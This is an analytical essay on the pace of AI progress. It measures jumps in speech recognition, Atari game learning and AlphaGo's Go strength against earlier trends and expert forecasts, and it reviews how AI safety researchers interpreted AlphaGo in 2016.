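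IBM's progress came from many smaller changes. In *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, Saon, Sercu and colleagues (2016) combined three kinds of network, one based on a design from the ImageNet contest, and reached an error rate of 8.6%. Better language models lowered it to 6.6%. IBM used about 2,000 hours of calls, roughly as much as Microsoft's older system had used in 2011, but made 61% fewer errors, so more recordings can't explain most of the improvement.

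### Microsoft's claim of human parity

In 2015 Saon and colleagues extrapolated from past trends that programs could match people on Switchboard "within the next decade". They put the human error rate at about 4%. In April 2016 Saon and colleagues wrote that further gains would be considerably harder and would probably need a breakthrough. That October, Microsoft announced that it had reached human parity, with an error rate of 5.9%, down from 6.3% a month earlier. Microsoft had published the first deep-network results on Switchboard in 2011, but Harry Shum, who ran its AI and research group, said of the 2016 result, "Even five years ago, I wouldn't have thought we could have achieved this."

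The claim of human parity depended on a new estimate of human performance as well as a better program. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced the 4% figure for human error to a "personal communication" with no clear origin. To replace it, they added the test recordings to the weekly work of professional transcribers without telling them. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected it. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. The program's error rates, as given in the paper's revised version of February 2017, were 5.8% and 11.0%. The Switchboard half contains about 21,400 words, so the program's lead there is about 21 words.

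This is a fair comparison with professionals doing routine work. People make fewer errors when they take more care, and Xiong and colleagues cite error rates of 4.1–4.5% for very careful transcription of a different test set. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (March 2017), IBM's researchers rejected the claim of parity after finding that expert transcribers made fewer errors when asked for high-quality work. Hannun, the first author of Deep Speech, also argued in *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) that recognisers still worked only for some people, most of the time. By then Microsoft had reached 5.1% on Switchboard but acknowledged that accents, noisy rooms and distant microphones remained difficult. These objections don't change the fall in error on Hub5'00, but they do make the date on which programs "reached human level" weak evidence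 of whether progress was sudden.

### Speech in the safety agendas

None of the 2014–2016 agendas uses speech recognition as evidence for or against a sudden jump. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark list it among AI's recent successes but don't discuss how quickly the gains came. Amodei and colleagues open "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with a list of fast-moving fields that omits speech recognition, although Amodei knew the work well enough that Hannun and colleagues thanked him in the Deep Speech paper.

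Amodei and colleagues mention speech as an example of a system that learns from clean recordings, does badly on noisy ones and may still assign high confidence to its answers. Hannun and colleagues had already measured the loss of accuracy, a more useful result for a research agenda about accidents than another record on Switchboard. Their network trained on clean speech got 9.2% of words wrong on clean recordings and 28.7% on noisy ones. Adding artificial noise to the training data cut the error rate on noisy recordings to 22.6%.

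Grace treated speech as evidence about the pace of progress, but she relied on Moore's plateau and a NIST chart from 2009. AI Impacts did not include speech among the 38 trends in its later study of jumps. Safety researchers who relied on these two sources would have learned that speech recognition had stalled, but not that it later sped up.

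## AlphaGo measured against earlier Go programs

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat a professional Go player without a handicap. In May 2014 the developer of one of the best earlier programs had guessed that this was ten years away. But Go programs had been improving by about one stone a year, and at that pace AlphaGo was only four or five years ahead of its rivals, a jump about the size of AlexNet's.

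### Learning Atari games from the screen

Networks for images and speech learned from examples that people had labelled. DeepMind wanted programs to learn by trial and error, an approach called reinforcement learning, in which the only feedback is a reward such as a game score. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a convolutional network trained on seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The network received the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, but no information about the rules.

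For each joystick action a on screen s, the network estimated Q(s, a), the total reward the player could expect from then on. Good estimates have to agree with the ones that follow them:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × (highest Q on the next screen)

Here r is the immediate reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusted the network to bring the two sides closer, and the program usually took the action with the highest Q. Learning from frames in order can fail badly because successive frames look so alike, so the program stored its last million frames and learned from random samples.

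DeepMind used the same network design and settings for every game, with one exception. In Space Invaders, skipping frames at the usual rate had made the lasers invisible. The average scores were:

| Game | Best earlier learning method | DeepMind's network | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 |
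| Q\*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

The network beat the expert on three of the seven games, each of which the expert had played for about two hours. It did badly on games that need long-term planning, and its score on Seaquest was only 6% of the expert's.

These scores can't be converted into years of past progress, because the earlier results were only about a year old and there was hardly any trend to measure. On Breakout, the two earlier methods had scored 5.2 and 6. Treating that difference as a normal year's progress would put DeepMind's network two centuries ahead. The size of the lead also depends on which earlier method is used for comparison. An evolutionary method with a hand-written object detector had scored 19 in its best game of Pong, against 21 for the network's best, and it did better than the network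 on Space Invaders.

According to *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), the method had learned dozens of games by 2014, and *Nature* published a paper on this work in 2015. The same learning method was used for every game, but it had to be trained separately on each one. A few games remained difficult, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success on a set of 57 games to 2020.

### How AlphaGo chooses a move

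A Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had found a reliable formula for judging who is ahead. The best earlier programs used Monte Carlo tree search. They played many fast, partly random games, called rollouts, from the current position to the end, and ran more of them for the moves that were winning most often. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes AlphaGo, which kept this search and added neural networks to guide it.

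DeepMind trained the policy network to imitate strong players, using about 30 million positions from the KGS server. The network gave every legal move a probability. It chose the same move as the human player 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best network from any other research group. DeepMind also trained a much cruder predictor for the rollouts, which matched the human move only 24% of the time but took 2 microseconds to choose a move instead of 3 milliseconds.

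A copy of the policy network then played against earlier versions of itself. The training algorithm made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely, so the copy learned to win instead of imitate. After a day and about 1.3 million games, it beat the original more than 80% of the time. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program.

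The value network estimated who would win from a given position. When DeepMind trained it on human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game are almost identical and share the same outcome. DeepMind therefore generated more than 30 million games of self-play and took one position from each. The network trained on these positions was nearly as accurate as playing a position out many times with the strong self-play network, and used 15,000 times less computation.

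During a match, the tree search follows one promising line of moves after another. At each point it picks the move with the highest total of Q, its average result so far, and a bonus:

bonus ∝ P ÷ (1 + N)

P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore tries moves that a strong player would consider early on, but the bonus shrinks with each try, so whether the search returns to a move depends more and more on its results. When the search reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout and uses this score to update every move that led there. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often.

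The imitating network supplied better probabilities for this search than the self-play network did, even though the self-play network was stronger. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while the self-play network had learned to concentrate on a single best one.

### Ratings and matches

DeepMind ran a tournament between AlphaGo and the best available Go programs, with about five seconds of computing per move:

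| Player | Elo rating | Rank | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, many machines | 3,140 | – | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs |
| Fan Hui | 2,908 | Professional 2 dan | – |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 2,890 | – | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 | 6 dan on KGS | 32 CPUs |
| Zen | 1,888 | 6 dan on KGS | 8 CPUs |
| Pachi | 1,298 | 2 dan on KGS | 16 CPUs |

A gap of 230 Elo points gives the stronger player a 79% chance of winning and corresponds roughly to one amateur dan on KGS. The single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi.

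The many-machine version played Fan Hui, the European champion, from 5 to 9 October 2015 and won all five formal games. It also lost two of five faster, informal games, which both sides had agreed beforehand would not count toward the match result. The overall score of 8–2 is almost exactly what a 232-point rating gap predicts, but it doesn't confirm the ratings because DeepMind used the same ten games to calculate them. Those games are also the only link between Fan Hui's rating and those of the other programs, so the gap between Crazy Stone and a professional is less certain than the gap between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo.

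In March 2016 a newer version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, called Lee the best player of the past decade. Hassabis was hardly neutral, but few Go players would have disagreed. Lee won the fourth game, and the fifth was close until he resigned after 280 moves.

The forum thread *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* lists later ratings on DeepMind's scale. The version that beat Lee had 3,739 points, Lee had about 3,600, and the version that beat Fan Hui had 3,144. AlphaGo had therefore gained nearly 600 points, or about two and a half dan, in five months. Okun reported from a 2017 Go summit in China that David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, gave a similar estimate of three stones. Silver warned that a one-stone difference between versions of AlphaGo may not equal a one-stone difference between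 people.

AlphaGo improved between its matches against Fan Hui and Lee without using more of the same chips. It ran on 176 GPUs against Fan Hui and on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, against Lee (Google DeepMind, 2017). The TPUs had about a quarter of the GPUs' rated power consumption.

### Extending the old trend

Grace's 2013 survey had found that Go programs improved by about one stone a year. A forecast based on that rate also depends on how far the best programs of 2013 were from professional strength. Those programs were about 5 or 6 dan on KGS. Zen had reached 5 dan there in 2011, according to the encyclopedia article *Computer Go*, and 6 dan was still the highest rank among AlphaGo's rivals in DeepMind's tournament.

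It is less clear where professional strength begins. Amateur grades are about one stone apart, but rating systems differ in how many they have. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, describes amateur grades that go up to 7 dan, with the professional ones above them. That would make professional 1 dan the eighth grade. DeepMind's chart places it above amateur 9 dan, which makes it the tenth. In March 2016 one player in the thread *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock* called this a mistake. The uncertainty about both ends gives a range:

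shortest: 8 − 6 = 2 years, or 2015

longest: 10 − 5 = 5 years, or 2018

Handicap games point to a date within this range. According to *The Mystery of Go* (2014), professionals were giving the best programs four stones in May 2014. Under the usual rules, that handicap is worth about three and a half free moves, so programs gaining a stone a year would have caught up with professionals by late 2017.

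Beating the strongest professionals would take longer. A professional grade was once worth about half a stone, and the grades have since moved closer together, according to *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*. DeepMind's ratings, which give a more direct estimate, put Lee about 700 points, or three amateur grades, above Fan Hui, so the trend would have reached Lee's level between 2018 and 2021.

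### What the experts expected

Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, was more pessimistic than the trend. When *Wired* asked him in 2014 how long it would take a machine to win without a handicap, he said "maybe ten years" and added that he didn't like making predictions. The article itself thought even this might be too optimistic. His guess and several others compare with AlphaGo's results as follows:

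| Forecast | Opponent | Expected date | How early AlphaGo was |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stone a year from 2013 | A professional | 2015–2018 | 0–3 years |
| One stone a year from 2013 | Lee Sedol | 2018–2021 | 2–5 years |
| Feng-Hsiung Hsu, 2007 | The best players | About 2017 | About 1 year |
| Rémi Coulom, 2014 | A professional | About 2024 | 8–9 years |
| David Levy, since the 1990s | The world champion | About 2035 | About 19 years |
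| Demis Hassabis, February 2015 | Champions | About 2016 | On time |

Coulom's guess implies slower progress than the one-stone trend. Closing a gap of three and a half stones in ten years requires a gain of only about a third of a stone a year. That rate was plausible in 2014. The best KGS rank rose only from 5 to 6 dan between 2011 and 2015, and Coulom had seen the slowdown in his own program.

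Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, predicted close to the right date but was wrong about the method. He expected programs to win with the kind of search that had worked in chess, and thought Monte Carlo methods would not matter much. Levy, a chess master with a long record of good forecasts about computer chess, explained his own error in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*. He had assumed that programmers could not make rapid progress because Go experts could not explain why one position was better than another. AlphaGo did not need such explanations because it learned from the moves.

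Simple extrapolation was more accurate than most experts' predictions. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the trend and expected programs to pass the best humans in about four years, which was about a year too early.

The three works that Silver and colleagues cited give weak support to the usual story that AlphaGo arrived a decade ahead of schedule. They wrote that people had thought a win over a professional was at least ten years away, but two of the works date from 2000 and 2002, so they are little guide to what anyone expected in 2015. The third is the *Wired* article with Coulom's hesitant guess. Cauwet and Teytaud nevertheless give much the same figure in *Human vs Machine*, just before the Lee match, and Hassabis was still using it in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026).

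### The size of the jump

AlphaGo's lead over the previous best program is easier to measure than its lead over a forecast, because DeepMind tested both on the same scale. One dan a year is about 230 points:

(3,140 − 1,929) ÷ 230 ≈ 5.3 years of progress

The comparison program was a 2015 version of Crazy Stone, at most about a year older than AlphaGo, so the discontinuity is between four and five years. The AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 was 7.9 years of progress ahead of Crazy Stone, which makes the jump by then about seven years. Both figures are below the ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity. AI Impacts found a four-year jump in chess in 2008.

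The recent slowdown changes this result a good deal. If programs had really gained only one dan in the four years before AlphaGo, the old rate was 0.25 dan a year:

5.3 ÷ 0.25 − 1 ≈ 20 years

That would be a moderate discontinuity. But KGS ranks are whole numbers, so a rise from 5 to 6 dan could reflect a gain of anywhere from almost nothing to almost two dan. If the gain was two dan, the jump is just under ten years. The long trend is the better guide because it covers three decades and doesn't depend on rounding. It also explains why AlphaGo beat the one-stone forecast by less than it beat Crazy Stone, since Go programs had fallen behind the trend after 2013 and part of AlphaGo's lead only closed that gap.

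### Warnings in 2014 and 2015

The idea behind AlphaGo was being discussed publicly by May 2014, when a reader of a blog that had reposted parts of the *Wired* article asked whether anyone had tried deep networks and reinforcement learning on Go. Another commenter replied that people had surely tried "lots of buzzwords". The first reader didn't expect the method to match the best programs either. A third commenter thought ten more years would be enough but found it hard to predict because Go research had such a small budget.

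By the end of that year, two groups had trained networks to predict expert moves. Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey of the University of Edinburgh reached 44% accuracy. Without search, their network beat GNU Go, an older program, in 86% of games, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Go*. A team from DeepMind, Google and the University of Toronto reached 55%, but its network won only 11% of games against Pachi. That December, *MIT Technology Review* ran a headline predicting that neural networks would beat the best human players.

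The most specific warning came from Hassabis, in a talk in Cambridge on 19 February 2015. Charles Matthews, who had taught him Go as a student, described the talk the next day in a forum post, *Go and AI* (Matthews, 2015). Matthews wrote that Hassabis had announced that Go would be a solved problem for AI by about 2016. DeepMind apparently already had a program about as strong as Matthews, a British 3 dan.

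Most of the replies were sceptical. Several people objected to the word "solved", which means perfect play to a mathematician. Matthews, though, was sure that Hassabis meant the level Deep Blue had reached in chess. One person offered to bet a few thousand against the prediction, and another wrote that anyone who talked about 2016 did not know what he was talking about. After DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, someone asked in Matthews's thread whether the first of them should now pay.

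Someone posting in February 2015 described most of AlphaGo's design, though he did not mention a value network. A neural network would suggest moves, and Monte Carlo tree search would examine them. Some people thought this could produce a program of professional strength, but to him it seemed "a bit of a leap of faith".

So an attentive outsider could have known that a large company was working on the problem, that its networks were improving and that there was an obvious next step, but not how quickly the program was getting stronger. If it was around 3 dan in February, it improved by at least five grades in eight months, while DeepMind published nothing about it. The developers saw a series of versions, which resembles the incremental premise, but the public saw a single jump, which resembles the discontinuity premise.

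### Adjusting for hardware and effort

Charts of computer Go strength show a steep rise in 2015, but they compare programs that ran on very different hardware. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, warns that programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs a year later.

DeepMind's own tests make it possible to divide up AlphaGo's lead. Its researchers removed parts of the program and measured how much weaker it became:

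| Program | Elo rating | Gain | Gain in dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 | – | – |
| AlphaGo with a policy network and rollouts | 2,416 | 487 | 2.1 |
| The same with a value network added | 2,890 | 474 | 2.1 |
| The same on many machines | 3,140 | 250 | 1.1 |

About two fifths of the lead came from the combination that the forum poster had described in February 2015. The value network, which was less expected, contributed about as much. Using 22 times as many GPUs added only about one dan, and expanding the cluster further to 280 GPUs added just 28 Elo points.

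Even the single-machine version of AlphaGo relied on eight GPUs, so comparing that version with earlier programs makes hardware look less important than it was. With two GPUs, AlphaGo's rating was 2,738. With one, it fell to 2,181, only about one dan above Crazy Stone. The sharp drop probably occurred because one GPU had to run both networks, so the single-GPU rating may understate the method's strength. AlphaGo also had only two seconds per move in these tests, less than Crazy Stone had in the main tournament.

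Increasing Crazy Stone's hardware from 32 CPUs to 1,202 would take a little over five doublings. In Grace's survey, each doubling added about 100 points to a Go program's rating, so Crazy Stone might have gained about 500 points, or a little over two dan. This estimate is generous, because the benefit shrinks as programs get stronger, but it leaves out AlphaGo's GPUs, which Crazy Stone couldn't use.

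With equal hardware, AlphaGo would still be about one to four dan ahead, depending on the estimation method. When DeepMind removed both networks and ran the search on the same 48 CPUs, the rating was 1,457, two dan below Crazy Stone. The hardware helped because it ran the networks. The match figures don't include the additional 50 GPUs used for about four weeks to train them.

Effort is harder to adjust for. The AlphaGo paper has twenty authors, while small teams had written most of the earlier programs. If twenty people made progress ten times as fast as two, they would have needed only about six months to gain 5.3 stones, and team size would explain the whole jump. But research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of people working on it, and nobody has measured how many stones an extra programmer adds.

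These adjustments help show how much of the jump came from new ideas, but the strength of the best program still rose just as suddenly. The *Great Eastern* also owed its record to unusual spending, and it was still much bigger than any earlier ship. The date of a result may depend on when a rich company decides to try, which safety researchers cannot learn from a chart of past ratings.

Other developers were also making progress, but more slowly. By the end of 2015, Facebook researchers had reached 5 dan on KGS with a program that combined a neural network with tree search. In July 2016, Zen beat a professional after receiving a two-stone handicap (*Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*). Programs had needed four stones in 2014, so Zen was still improving by about one stone a year. It was some way behind the October 2015 version of AlphaGo, and further behind the version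 that beat Lee.

AI Impacts does not appear to have finished the hardware-adjusted study of Go that it had wanted. In its 2020 page on Go, Grace found that programs took more than thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman play, which she dated to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. She did not calculate how far AlphaGo was ahead of the earlier trend.

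## How safety researchers read AlphaGo in 2016

On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that the win was a sign that little time might be left before powerful AI. Other people who thought about AI risk were impressed but drew milder conclusions. They mostly agreed about what had happened, but disagreed about whether it meant powerful AI would come sooner, more suddenly, or neither. AlphaGo was fairly good evidence that powerful AI would come sooner, but much weaker evidence that it would come suddenly.

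### Sooner and more suddenly

Image recognition had already shown that AI can reach a milestone early without a very sudden jump. Programs matched a trained person at classifying images years before the earlier trend predicted, mostly because progress stayed faster after AlexNet. People who followed the annual ImageNet contest had reason to expect good machine vision sooner, but not in a single jump.

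Conversely, someone who already expected powerful AI to arrive in one leap around 2060 could take a leap in Go as confirmation without changing their estimated date.

The usual rule for updating on evidence shows why one match can matter more to one question than to the other:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result on view A ÷ chance of the result on view B)

Suppose someone gives even odds to AI progress being generally fast or generally slow. They think a Go program of professional strength by 2016 had a 50% chance if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. AlphaGo makes the fast view five times as likely as the slow one, or 83% likely. Suppose they also give even odds to progress being lumpy, with a few big advances, or smooth, with many small ones. A jump of four or five years in one game, when a rich company enters a small field, isn't very surprising on either view. If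 it had a 60% chance under lumpy progress and a 40% chance under smooth progress, the probability of the lumpy view rises only from 50% to 60%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who treated AlphaGo as strong evidence of jumps needed a reason to think such a result would be rare if progress were smooth.

### Three claims in Yudkowsky's post

Yudkowsky warned in the January post that people outside the field take alarm too easily, and said that neither Deep Blue's win at chess nor robotic cars had been a sign of short timelines. He thought AlphaGo was such a sign, and made three claims about it.

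He first claimed, citing the paper that described AlphaGo, that the program was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. Silver and colleagues had actually written that people expected such a win to be at least a decade away. AlphaGo was only about four to seven years ahead of the long-term trend, depending on the version.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom noted in 2014 that Go programs were improving by about one dan a year and wrote that at this rate they "might beat the human world champion in about a decade". This was the clearest expectation a prominent safety researcher had published before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo won about eight years earlier than it implied. Part of the surprise came from overestimating how far programs had to go. Ten years at one dan a year implies a gap of ten grades, but DeepMind's ratings put Lee only five to eight grades above the best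 programs of 2013.

Yudkowsky also thought that people can learn Go largely by intuition because the human cortex's learning method works on many kinds of problem. He reasoned that if deep learning could do something similar, and a single design could also learn many Atari games, then human intelligence might be "not that complicated" and current algorithms might already have some of its foundations. He didn't claim that deep learning would itself lead to the most dangerous systems.

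AlphaGo gave this idea some support. Its self-play network could usually beat Pachi without looking ahead, which is about as close to intuition as a Go program can get. But it had first learned from human games, and it could only play Go. The Atari programs also had to learn each game separately. Hassabis said in early 2016 that DeepMind would try training on self-play alone, and AlphaGo Zero succeeded with this approach in 2017. The method was therefore more general than the 2016 evidence could show, though it still needed a game with exact rules and a clear winner.

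If the claim about the cortex is right, fewer unknown ingredients remain to be found, which mostly affects timing. The claim supports a jump only if one of the remaining ingredients would greatly improve many abilities at once. Yudkowsky didn't think the existing methods were elegant. That September he wrote that it was amazing neural networks worked at all, and compared AlphaGo to a trillion spiders building nuclear weapons out of tissue paper.

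The third claim was that AlphaGo counted against the view that everything "always stays on a smooth exponential trend", even when AI isn't improving itself. One clear jump is enough to disprove "always". But Grace's survey for MIRI had already reported a jump in chess and the surprise at ImageNet, and she had still concluded that progress was mostly smooth. The discontinuity premise requires a very large step in broad ability, and AlphaGo was a few years ahead in one game. Yudkowsky added that the point "was already obvious" to him, so AlphaGo can't have changed his mind much about jumps.

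### A prediction made in private

Yudkowsky also wrote that in private conversation he had previously named a neural algorithm performing sharply above trend at Go as a warning sign. He may well have, but this is weak evidence for people who weren't there, because they can't check how he worded it or how many other signs he named. If he had named five, each with a 20% chance of appearing within a few years whatever the truth about AI, there was a 67% chance that at least one would appear. The sign also depended on Go progress being sharply above trend, and he had overstated how far above trend it was.

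He publicly named the next possible sign, a similar jump in machines' ability to write programs. He gave no deadline or measure, so the prediction could not be proven wrong.

In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) scored forecasts he had published a year earlier with a confidence level for each, a practice that would have made such predictions useful. Seven of the eleven he could score came true. His Brier score was 0.22, where lower is better and always saying 50% gets 0.25. That is a modest result for someone who followed the field closely, and a reason for caution about anyone's remembered successes.

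### Surprise at the date

The Future of Life Institute asked several AI researchers about AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui and published their answers on 28 January in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016). Francesca Rossi of IBM said researchers had not expected the win so soon. Victoria Krakovna, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded the institute, said many experts had not expected it within a decade.

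Safety researchers were unsure how big AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was. Stuart Russell, who had co-written the Future of Life Institute's research priorities, found it very impressive but couldn't yet say whether it was as big as Deep Blue's victory, because the best players were much stronger than Fan Hui. He also wouldn't confidently predict that people would stay ahead for long. Bart Selman, another AI researcher, considered AlphaGo a more significant advance in methods than Deep Blue, but a lesser one in absolute performance.

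After the Lee match, Russell said in Conn's *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (2016) that, seen from a distance, there was nothing "really radically new" in AlphaGo's design. Tree search, neural networks and reinforcement learning all dated from the 1950s or earlier, and even rollouts were at least a decade old. Researchers had assumed that these methods would not be enough for Go, and that a program would have to split the board into separate fights, analyse each one and combine the results, as people do. Russell had hoped they were right, because an AI acting in the real world would probably need the same skill. AlphaGo won without it, and he concluded that existing techniques "may be more powerful than we thought".

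Krakovna concluded that general AI might be fewer breakthroughs away than people had believed. If Go had seemed to need a breakthrough and didn't, other problems might not need one either.

Russell's account makes AlphaGo weaker evidence for jumps caused by new ideas. Yudkowsky credited DeepMind with a "big insight", while Russell saw known techniques that nobody had combined in this way or run on so much hardware. The facts fit Russell's description better, since a forum poster had outlined most of the design in February 2015, although the value network was less expected. A new combination of old techniques can still surprise people, as AlexNet did, so Russell's account doesn't rule out jumps.

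### Brundage's case for being less surprised

Miles Brundage, who was then studying how to forecast AI progress, gave the most careful contemporary estimate of how surprising AlphaGo was in his essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (28 February 2016). He argued that a fair comparison has to adjust for hardware, training data and effort. He thought these adjustments made the result slightly less impressive, but he was still impressed by it. He also noted that rival programs were changing quickly. An experimental version of Zen, reportedly using neural networks, had briefly reached 7 dan on KGS that January, one grade above the programs in DeepMind's tournament.

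He also doubted that experts had expected Go to take another decade. He knew of no careful survey, and the claim usually relied on Coulom's guess in *Wired*. Around the start of 2015, he had asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most. Game researchers at a meeting around the same time had generally agreed that a serious effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

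Brundage reported these conversations only afterwards, so they have some of the same weakness as Yudkowsky's. But he had made a similar prediction in public on 6 January 2015, when he tweeted that DeepMind would probably "make some big progress on Go" in 2015 or 2016. The forecast was vague, but it had a date and was based on public evidence, the late 2014 paper in which DeepMind and others had trained a network to predict expert moves.

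Brundage's essay argued partly for smooth progress, but it also explained how a jump could happen. He pointed out that extra hardware alone had taken AlphaGo from amateur to professional level. If DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later with the same algorithms and much faster computers, its program might have gone from amateur to superhuman in a single step. On this account, a field can jump suddenly if it waits while computers improve. Bostrom had described a similar case, in which everything is ready except one key insight. Such a wait is unlikely, however, if companies start projects as soon as they look affordable, and Brundage suspected that this had happened with Go.

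He was also more cautious than Yudkowsky about generality. He wrote that deep reinforcement learning was a general way of building narrow systems, and that progress on it didn't imply much progress towards a general system, which would have to carry what it learned from one task to another.

### The match against Lee Sedol

By March the result was less surprising. On 8 March, the day before the first game, forecasters on the website Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and those on Metaculus gave it 64%. The January announcement had changed forecasts more, raising the estimated chance of a Go milestone in 2016 from roughly 20% to roughly 90%. Even the earlier figure, if it held steady each year, would imply an average wait of five years rather than a decade.

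In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), written while AlphaGo was winning the third game of the match, Yudkowsky made a stronger argument about jumps than before. AlphaGo had gone from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee in only five months. He expected the same pattern later with more general methods: an exciting result, a flood of researchers and computing power, and a much bigger result a few months after that. He thought AI was entering a "jumpy unpredictable phase", even before it could improve itself.

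He also argued that AI spends very little time near human level, and joked that programs had been about as good as the best players for one week in late January. DeepMind's later ratings suggest a longer period. AlphaGo gained nearly 600 points in the five months between the matches, or about 120 a month. At that rate, it would take more than three months to go from 200 points below Lee to 200 above, a range in which the weaker side would win about a quarter of the games or more. Three months is still very short compared with the decades programs had needed to reach that range.

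During the first game he had tweeted that he would be most surprised if either player won by three games to two. That was a public prediction, and it came true, but it wasn't a hard test. Two equal players produce a score of 4–1 or 5–0 about 38% of the time. The exact score also doesn't suggest that AlphaGo was overwhelmingly stronger. Its later rating of 3,739, against about 3,600 for Lee, gives

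E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−139/400)) ≈ 0.69

A player who wins 69% of games has a 35% chance of winning a five-game match 4–1. A player who wins 95% of games has a 20% chance, because a 5–0 win is much more likely.

After Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note to his post saying that the result at least partly invalidated it. He wrote that the range in which a machine is superhuman in some ways but still flawed enough for a person to beat "may be generally wider than I thought". This matters for the discontinuity premise because a wider range leaves more time to study strong but flawed systems. He wrote that MIRI had done little work on such systems because they appear only when AI improves itself slowly or not at all, and that it was just starting to consider those cases. MIRI published its machine-learning agenda later that year.

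In the thread *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* on the forum LessWrong, one reader thought Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to bet against neural networks and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach. If AI was going to come from neural networks, safety research on other kinds of system might be wasted, whether or not progress was sudden.

### Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky also claimed that AlphaGo had settled part of an old argument. In 2008 he and Robin Hanson had debated whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, and he now wrote that everything about AlphaGo matched his "local" model. A single company had passed its rivals without trading with them. Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2008 that AI companies didn't exchange software modules, and Hanson had answered that they would as AI got better. AI had improved by 2016, but Yudkowsky saw no more trade than before.

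AlphaGo is the best example of a case where the two sides had written down different expectations, and it favoured Yudkowsky's view on the trade in modules. It is weaker evidence that DeepMind was far ahead because of a secret insight, since the company reused tree search that others had published and games people had played on a public server, and Facebook was already combining a neural network with search.

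Hanson replied on his blog that small, secretive teams often make big gains in a single product. A Go program is a single product, so even a large jump was "not obviously a significant outlier" among software projects. Human-level AI would have to do nearly every mental task that matters to an economy, and he saw no sign that one team could advance on all of them at once. His view therefore allowed for AlphaGo, but he explained this only after the match, and hardly any result on a single task could count against it. He said that a dataset of software projects would count against it if some kind of AI showed unusually large gains across an unusually wide range of uses.

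Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016) doesn't mention AlphaGo, although the discussion it records took place about five weeks after the match. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, saw some possibility that a few more advances as big as deep learning would be enough for human-level AI. Hanson disagreed, mainly because he thought the brain has many different modules, so improving one helps the whole only a little. He and Yudkowsky therefore differed over how many separate things a mind has to do well, and AlphaGo's success can't settle that disagreement because the program does only one thing well.

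### Karnofsky's estimate of the date

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy and took part in that conversation, published two posts the following month. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 6 May, Karnofsky (2016) gave at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would be developed within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support at least 10%, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

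AlphaGo was one of the recent advances behind this estimate, and Karnofsky called it "debatable" whether the result was surprising given the investment and hardware involved. He was more interested in how many different problems deep learning could help with. AI might need a very large number of specialised insights, he wrote, or a few general ones might bring rapid progress almost everywhere. Most earlier AI research looked like the first possibility, but the recent results in vision, speech, Go and Atari gave some support to the second. One to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough for such rapid progress.

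The list made progress in speech look more sudden than it was, because it compared the 2011 network with an older model trained on the same recordings rather than with the best older system. This matters little for Karnofsky's argument, which depended on the same method working in many fields, not on a sudden jump in any of them.

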